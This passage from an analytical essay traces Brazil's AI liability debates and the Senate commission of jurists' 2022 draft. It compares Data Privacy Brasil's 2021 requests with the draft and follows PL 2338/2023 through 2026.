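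The fault rule would still apply to claims by people who are neither customers nor suing the state. This group includes the arrested man if he sues the software company, because the police bought the product. It probably also includes a job applicant rejected by an employer's software. Such people have no contract through which to demand safeguards, and often do not know that anyone used AI on them until something goes wrong.

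### Alternatives to a single rule

On 13 May 2022 the Senate's commission of jurists held a panel on liability regimes, according to its minutes (Senado Federal, 2022). Fernandes (2022) describes that round of hearings in *Nem subjetiva, nem objetiva*. Jurists including Caitlin Mulholland, Anderson Schreiber and Nelson Rosenvald rejected the general fault rule. Speakers also argued that the Civil Code and the Consumer Defence Code already provided ways to hold people liable, and that one generic rule would be useless or even dangerous because AI systems differ so much.

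The associations supported the text, but their own premise was that existing law already protects people well enough to make new penalties unnecessary. If so, it is hard to see why Brazil needed a new default rule on fault. Deleting Article 6(VI) would have been more consistent with the rest of the manifesto. This inconsistency is the strongest objection to the rule, partly because it doesn't depend on predicting how judges would apply it.

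Fernandes, a lawyer and founder of the research institute IP.rec, agreed that the fault rule was wrong but disagreed with leaving the matter to the codes. He argued that neither classic regime fits AI, because fault-based liability would be unfair to victims, who cannot get at the evidence, and strict liability would be unfair to developers. By strict liability he meant a regime like the one for nuclear accidents, where the defendant has almost no defence. Most of the bill's critics used the term for something less harsh.

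His alternative was what the Brazilian jurist Pontes de Miranda called "transubjective" liability, which already covers cases such as employers' liability for their employees and owners' liability for their animals. The law presumes the defendant liable because of a risk inherent in the thing or person under their control, and the defendant can escape liability only by proving a defence that the statute allows. In the face-recognition case, the arrested man would show that a false match led to his arrest, and the company would then have to prove a defence. It might prove that the police had switched off a safeguard, if Congress had put that defence on the list. Fernandes did not draft such a list. If it included many defences, the regime would come close to a fault rule with the burden of proof reversed.

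IRIS proposed dividing liability by type of defendant. Silva and colleagues wanted companies and public institutions to be strictly liable according to their role in the supply chain. Individual employees, researchers, programmers and users would be liable only if they were personally at fault, although a court could make them prove they were not at fault when they held the evidence. Victims would be compensated quickly, and the companies could argue afterwards over who should pay. This handles long supply chains better than Article 6(VI), because the people who know how the system was built would have to work out who was to blame.

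The FGV researchers also asked for a risk-based model of responsibility, but they were writing mainly about how strictly the state should regulate different systems. Their proposal would determine which developers have to document and test their products, without settling who has to compensate the man arrested at the station.

### Data Privacy Brasil's position on the substitute

Data Privacy Brasil is not known to have responded publicly to the substitute between the vote and early 2022, and neither are Bioni, Rafael Zanatta and Mariana Rielli, who wrote the organization's 2020 submission. The documented criticism of the fault rule comes from others.

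Bioni and Dias (2020), in *Responsabilidade civil na proteção de dados pessoais*, argued that Brazilian lawyers were too preoccupied with whether a liability regime is strict or fault-based. They called this a false duality and thought it more important to examine the detailed elements of the legal rules. Their argument resembles the search for a middle way at the Senate hearings, but it concerned the LGPD and the Consumer Defence Code and came a year before Canziani wrote Article 6(VI), so treating it as a judgment on the substitute would go too far.

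The best evidence of a collective position is the letter that Coalizão Direitos na Rede sent to the jurists on 30 June 2022. The attached list of members includes Data Privacy Brasil's research association, but three of the coalition's officers, including Fernandes, signed the letter. The chapter on liability uses the same unusual phrase as his essay, *imposição objetal*, to describe how strict liability attaches to a thing rather than to a person's conduct, so his influence on that chapter seems more likely than the group's.

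The chapter on impact assessments opens with a two-sentence definition that matches, word for word, a passage that Data Privacy Brasil quoted in its technical note from its own 2020 submission. Either someone from the group helped draft the chapter or the drafters borrowed the group's text. Data Privacy Brasil later signed an open letter by Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2023), which supported the jurists' draft. Bioni had helped write that draft as a member of the commission.

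## The Senate's commission of jurists and the influence of the criticism

The Senate was considering its own AI bills before PL 21/2020 arrived. Senator Styvenson Valentim had introduced PL 5051/2019, and Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo had introduced PL 872/2021. The second bill aimed to bring international ethical guidelines into Brazilian law, mainly those of the OECD and the Montreal Declaration, a Canadian statement of principles for AI. On 26 May 2021 senators proposed 17 amendments to it, on subjects including jobs, hate speech and civil liability. The Senate decided to hold a debate before going further.

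The Senate held a thematic debate session on 16 July 2021, ten days after deputies had voted for urgency on PL 21/2020 and about six weeks before Data Privacy Brasil wrote its note. The transcript, Senado Federal's *81ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2021), lists twelve invited speakers. Five were federal officials and four represented technology trade associations, but none came from a digital rights group. Luis Felipe Monteiro, the federal secretary for digital government, thought PL 872/2021 needed more public discussion, but warned against limits that would hold back the economy. Senator Eduardo Girão, who chaired the session, mentioned the European Union's new proposal and the Chamber's urgent bill.

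PL 21/2020 reached the Senate that September. On 17 February 2022, the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, created the commission of jurists by Act 4 of 2022. The Senate formally installed the commission on 30 March, when its members first met. *Senado Federal instala comissão de juristas para elaborar o projeto de regulação* (Palhares, 2022) gives 30 March as the date of creation, but the commission's record in Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) confirms 17 February. The jurists had 120 days from installation, and Pacheco later gave them another 120, until 7 December.

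The commission's official purpose was only to help senators prepare one substitute for the three pending bills. Palhares, a lawyer at BMA, also gives a political reason for creating it. Civil society groups and some jurists had criticised the Chamber for acting too fast, and speakers at the Senate's own debates had asked for a much wider discussion. The complaint about speed came up again at the commission's first hearing, where the computer scientist Virgílio Almeida said that other governments were moving slowly on AI and that Brazil's pace was worrying, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) for 28 April.

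### The members and the hearings

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the 18-member commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor in Brasília, was the rapporteur. The jurists heard more than 50 speakers over four days in April and May, collected 102 written contributions and held an international seminar in June.

On 18 May the commission divided the drafting among five subgroups. Bioni coordinated the one on risk categories and impact assessment, the subject on which Data Privacy Brasil had made its most detailed requests. Two researchers from the group's association, Marina Garrote and Paula Guedes, helped with research, and Bioni thanked them for it during the commission's work. This is the closest documented link between the group and the drafting.

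Three people connected with Data Privacy Brasil also spoke at the hearings. Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes, who taught at its school and was writing a doctorate on impact reports, appeared on the risk panel on 29 April. The full statement is in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) for that day. Gomes distinguished two ways of assessing risk. In the first, a company works through a checklist to show it has obeyed the law. In the second, it tries to find out whether the system will harm people's rights and to prevent that harm. Gomes wanted developers to use the second approach while they were still building the system.

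Gomes objected that all three bills referred to managing or mitigating risk without creating an impact assessment or setting out a procedure for one. They also seemed to deal with risk only after a product was on the market. This criticism fits the substitute, from which Canziani had removed Bismarck's definition of an impact report.

Renato Leite Monteiro, a founder of Data Privacy Brasil who by then led privacy work at Twitter, spoke on 12 May about the right to an explanation. Monteiro argued that the LGPD already implied such a right, and that companies could honour it without publishing their source code, provided people got enough clear information to understand an automated decision and challenge it. Monteiro named three obstacles: trade secrets, the mathematics involved, and the opacity of some machine-learning systems. Impact reports and official powers to demand information, Monteiro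 said, could partly overcome them. Senado Federal's *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) shows Monteiro also drawing on doctoral research and speaking from Twitter's point of view, so these arguments were not simply the group's position.

The next day, Rafael Zanatta represented the research association on the panel about supervision, as Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records. The commission's summary of the hearings quoted his view that the law had to incorporate "positive obligations", meaning duties to act. The commission listed him among twelve speakers who wanted more than a declaration of principles, and reported that most speakers agreed. Others, including the lawyer Ana Paula Bialer, preferred a principles-only law.

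### The note's requests and the December 2022 draft

The commission approved its text unanimously on 1 December 2022 and sent it to Pacheco with a letter dated 6 December. The draft has 45 articles, compared with 10 in the substitute. The table compares the draft with what Data Privacy Brasil asked for in 2021.

| Request in the technical note | Commission's draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Informational self-determination as the first foundation, with innovation and free enterprise last | Included in Art. 2, VIII, just after innovation and free enterprise | Adopted, in a different order |
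| Consumer protection and public awareness of AI among the aims | Foundations in Art. 2, VII and X | Adopted |
| Principles of inclusion, precaution and prevention | Art. 3, V and XI | Adopted, without the note's definitions |
| Compulsory impact report for high-risk systems | Art. 22 | Adopted |
| Publication of the report | Publication of its conclusions, subject to trade secrets (Art. 26) | Changed |
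| Participation of affected people in preparing the report | At the authority's discretion at first (Art. 24, § 3); compulsory for updates (Art. 25, § 2) | Changed |
| Separate chapter on government use | One article (Art. 21) | Changed |
| Public deliberation before any government use | Public consultation and hearing for high-risk systems (Art. 21, I) | Changed |
| Government impact reports whatever the level of risk | Publication of preliminary risk assessments whatever the level of risk (Art. 21, VI) | Changed |
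| No business secrecy against audits of government systems (argued, but not drafted) | Trade secrets still protected (Arts. 20, 26 and 43) | Absent |
| Multisector council | None | Absent |
| Enforcement by existing regulators in coordination | A central authority that coordinates with them (Arts. 32 to 34) | Changed |

The two texts are closest on impact assessment, though the commission's procedure is much more detailed. Before launch, the supplier must classify the system's risk and record the result. The authority can overrule that classification. If the system is high-risk, professionals with "functional independence" must assess it, recording how likely harm is, how serious it would be, how many people it could affect and what tests the developers ran. The assessment continues throughout the system's life.

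The commission also set a threshold for precaution, which the group's wording lacked. Under Article 24 of the draft, assessors must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence, but only where a system could have irreversible or hard-to-reverse effects.

Public participation came out weaker in the draft. The authority may require companies to involve affected groups in the first assessment, depending on the risk and the company's size, whereas the draft itself requires at least simplified consultation for later updates. People could therefore be guaranteed a say only after the system was in use, when changing it would be harder. Gomes and the technical note had both emphasized the period before launch.

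### What the commission added

Data Privacy Brasil had left "high-risk" undefined, but the commission listed 14 high-risk uses in Article 17, including recruitment, credit scoring, medical applications, biometric identification and decisions about essential public services. The authority could add to the list after consulting the public. Article 14 banned some uses, such as illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by the state.

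The draft also has a chapter on rights, although the note had suggested no changes to the bill's rights. People could request an explanation, due within 15 days, with one extension allowed. If a decision significantly affected them, they could contest it and ask for human review. They could take complaints to administrative bodies and to court.

These additions matter more to the benefit claimants in the earlier example than most of what the group requested. Software that helps decide whether to reduce or withdraw social security payments would be high-risk. The agency would have to hold a public hearing before using it, and a claimant could demand reasons and a human decision. If the agency ignored the law, the new authority could suspend the software. Article 36 set fines for private companies of up to 2 per cent of Brazilian turnover, capped at R$50 million per breach.

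The commission also rejected the substitute's general fault rule. Article 27 of its draft makes suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, to the extent that each contributed to the harm. For other systems, it presumes fault and the defendant has to disprove it. Consumer cases stay under the Consumer Defence Code.

The man arrested after a false face match would be in a much stronger position. Police could use continuous biometric identification in public places only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation, and that law would have to require an official to check the match before acting on it. If police arrested him anyway, he could sue the software company without proving negligence. The company could still avoid liability under Article 28 by proving that someone else alone caused the harm, so it would probably blame the police.

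None of this came from the note, which did not recommend a particular liability rule. At the May hearing, Anderson Schreiber advised against a single regime, which he compared to having one liability rule for every use of medicine. Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, speaking for the technology manufacturers' association P&D Brasil in April, asked for liability to depend on the level of risk. He cited a 2020 European Parliament resolution that kept fault-based liability for low-risk systems. The commission's two levels resemble that model.

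### How far the influence can be traced

Bioni's role is good evidence that Data Privacy Brasil's ideas reached the draft. The subgroup Bioni led worked with the organization's researchers on the part of the draft that most resembles the note. Bioni had also proposed a hybrid of state regulation and self-regulation in 2020. That idea appears in the commission's letter, which recommends "co-regulation", in which the affected sectors help make the rules.

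But this evidence concerns Bioni and the researchers and does not show that the 2021 note changed anyone's mind. There is no mention of the note in the commission's letter. Bioni could have brought the same ideas to the Senate even if the group had never written to the Chamber. Showing that the note itself had an effect would require something like a subgroup draft with text copied from the note's annex, or a member's account of using it.

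The letter also gives a different reason for devoting a whole section to impact assessment, which is the tool's prominence in American and European rules and proposals. The European influence is easier to see in the risk categories. At the first hearing, Fabro Steibel of the Institute for Technology and Society recommended the EU proposal's graded approach, from prohibited uses to uses the state should encourage, with the contents adapted to Brazil. The next day, the labour lawyer Priscila Lauande Rodrigues described the proposal's bans on subliminal techniques, the exploitation of vulnerable people and social scoring. Article 14 of the draft contains the same three bans. The draft's high-risk list also covers recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and worker monitoring, all of which Rodrigues had listed from the EU text.

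The commission denied that it was transplanting foreign law, citing its attention to racism and structural inequality in Brazil. The draft defines direct and indirect discrimination drawing on an inter-American convention against racism. Those definitions are a real difference, though the framework of risk levels is still recognisably European.

Many other critics were asking for the same things as Data Privacy Brasil. Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, told the jurists that declarations of principle were not enough. Citing research in several Latin American countries and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 states had adopted, Venturini wanted governments to be required to study the human rights impact of AI before using it, involve affected groups and publish the results. Because so many speakers agreed that principles were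 not enough, the commission would probably have gone beyond them without anyone from Data Privacy Brasil.

The Senate's earlier interest in AI helps to explain why senators did not simply pass the Chamber's text, but it explains less about the turn towards binding duties, which came later, with the commission. PL 872/2021 had begun mainly as a set of ethical principles, and most of the guests at the 2021 debate were officials and industry representatives.

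The commission did not adopt some of the group's proposals, which suggests that the group's influence was not large. The group had wanted a multisector council and enforcement by existing regulators. The commission left out the council and put one authority at the centre of enforcement, with a permanent forum where it would consult other public regulators. The executive could have chosen an existing body as this authority, so it was not necessarily the all-powerful regulator that the group had warned against, but the arrangement still differed from the group's draft. Data Privacy Brasil probably helped shape the rules on impact assessment and precaution, but its influence on the risk list, liability and penalties is much harder to establish.

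The commission also left itself open to the complaint that it had started afresh without explaining why. Its mandate to prepare a substitute allowed an entirely new text, but its letter only names the three pending bills at the beginning and does not discuss them, even though 413 deputies had voted for one of them. In the commission's summary of the hearings, Paulo Rená objects that PL 21/2020 had no method of supervision, and Raquel Lima Saraiva of IP.rec objects that it had no penalties. The jurists did not adopt these objections as their own reasons for starting again. A few pages on what was worth keeping from the Chamber's bill would have answered the complaint.

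### PL 2338/2023 since the commission

Pacheco introduced the draft as PL 2338/2023. On 10 December 2024, senators shelved PL 21/2020 and passed a version of the new bill, which they sent to the Chamber for review. The comparison above is with the jurists' draft and may not hold for the text that senators approved two years later. In September 2025, four years after its note on PL 21/2020, Data Privacy Brasil made a submission to the Chamber's special committee on the new bill.

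The Chamber has been slow this time. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote, saying that deputies were still preparing their text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The talks matter because the bill must return to the Senate if deputies amend it. By July Congress had put the vote off until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The rapporteur is Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the PP party, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

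On 1 October 2026 the bill was still before the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Congress also had a separate bill on the governance of AI in the public sector, PL 846/2026. If passed, it would give government use of AI its own law, whereas Data Privacy Brasil had asked in 2021 for a separate chapter on it.
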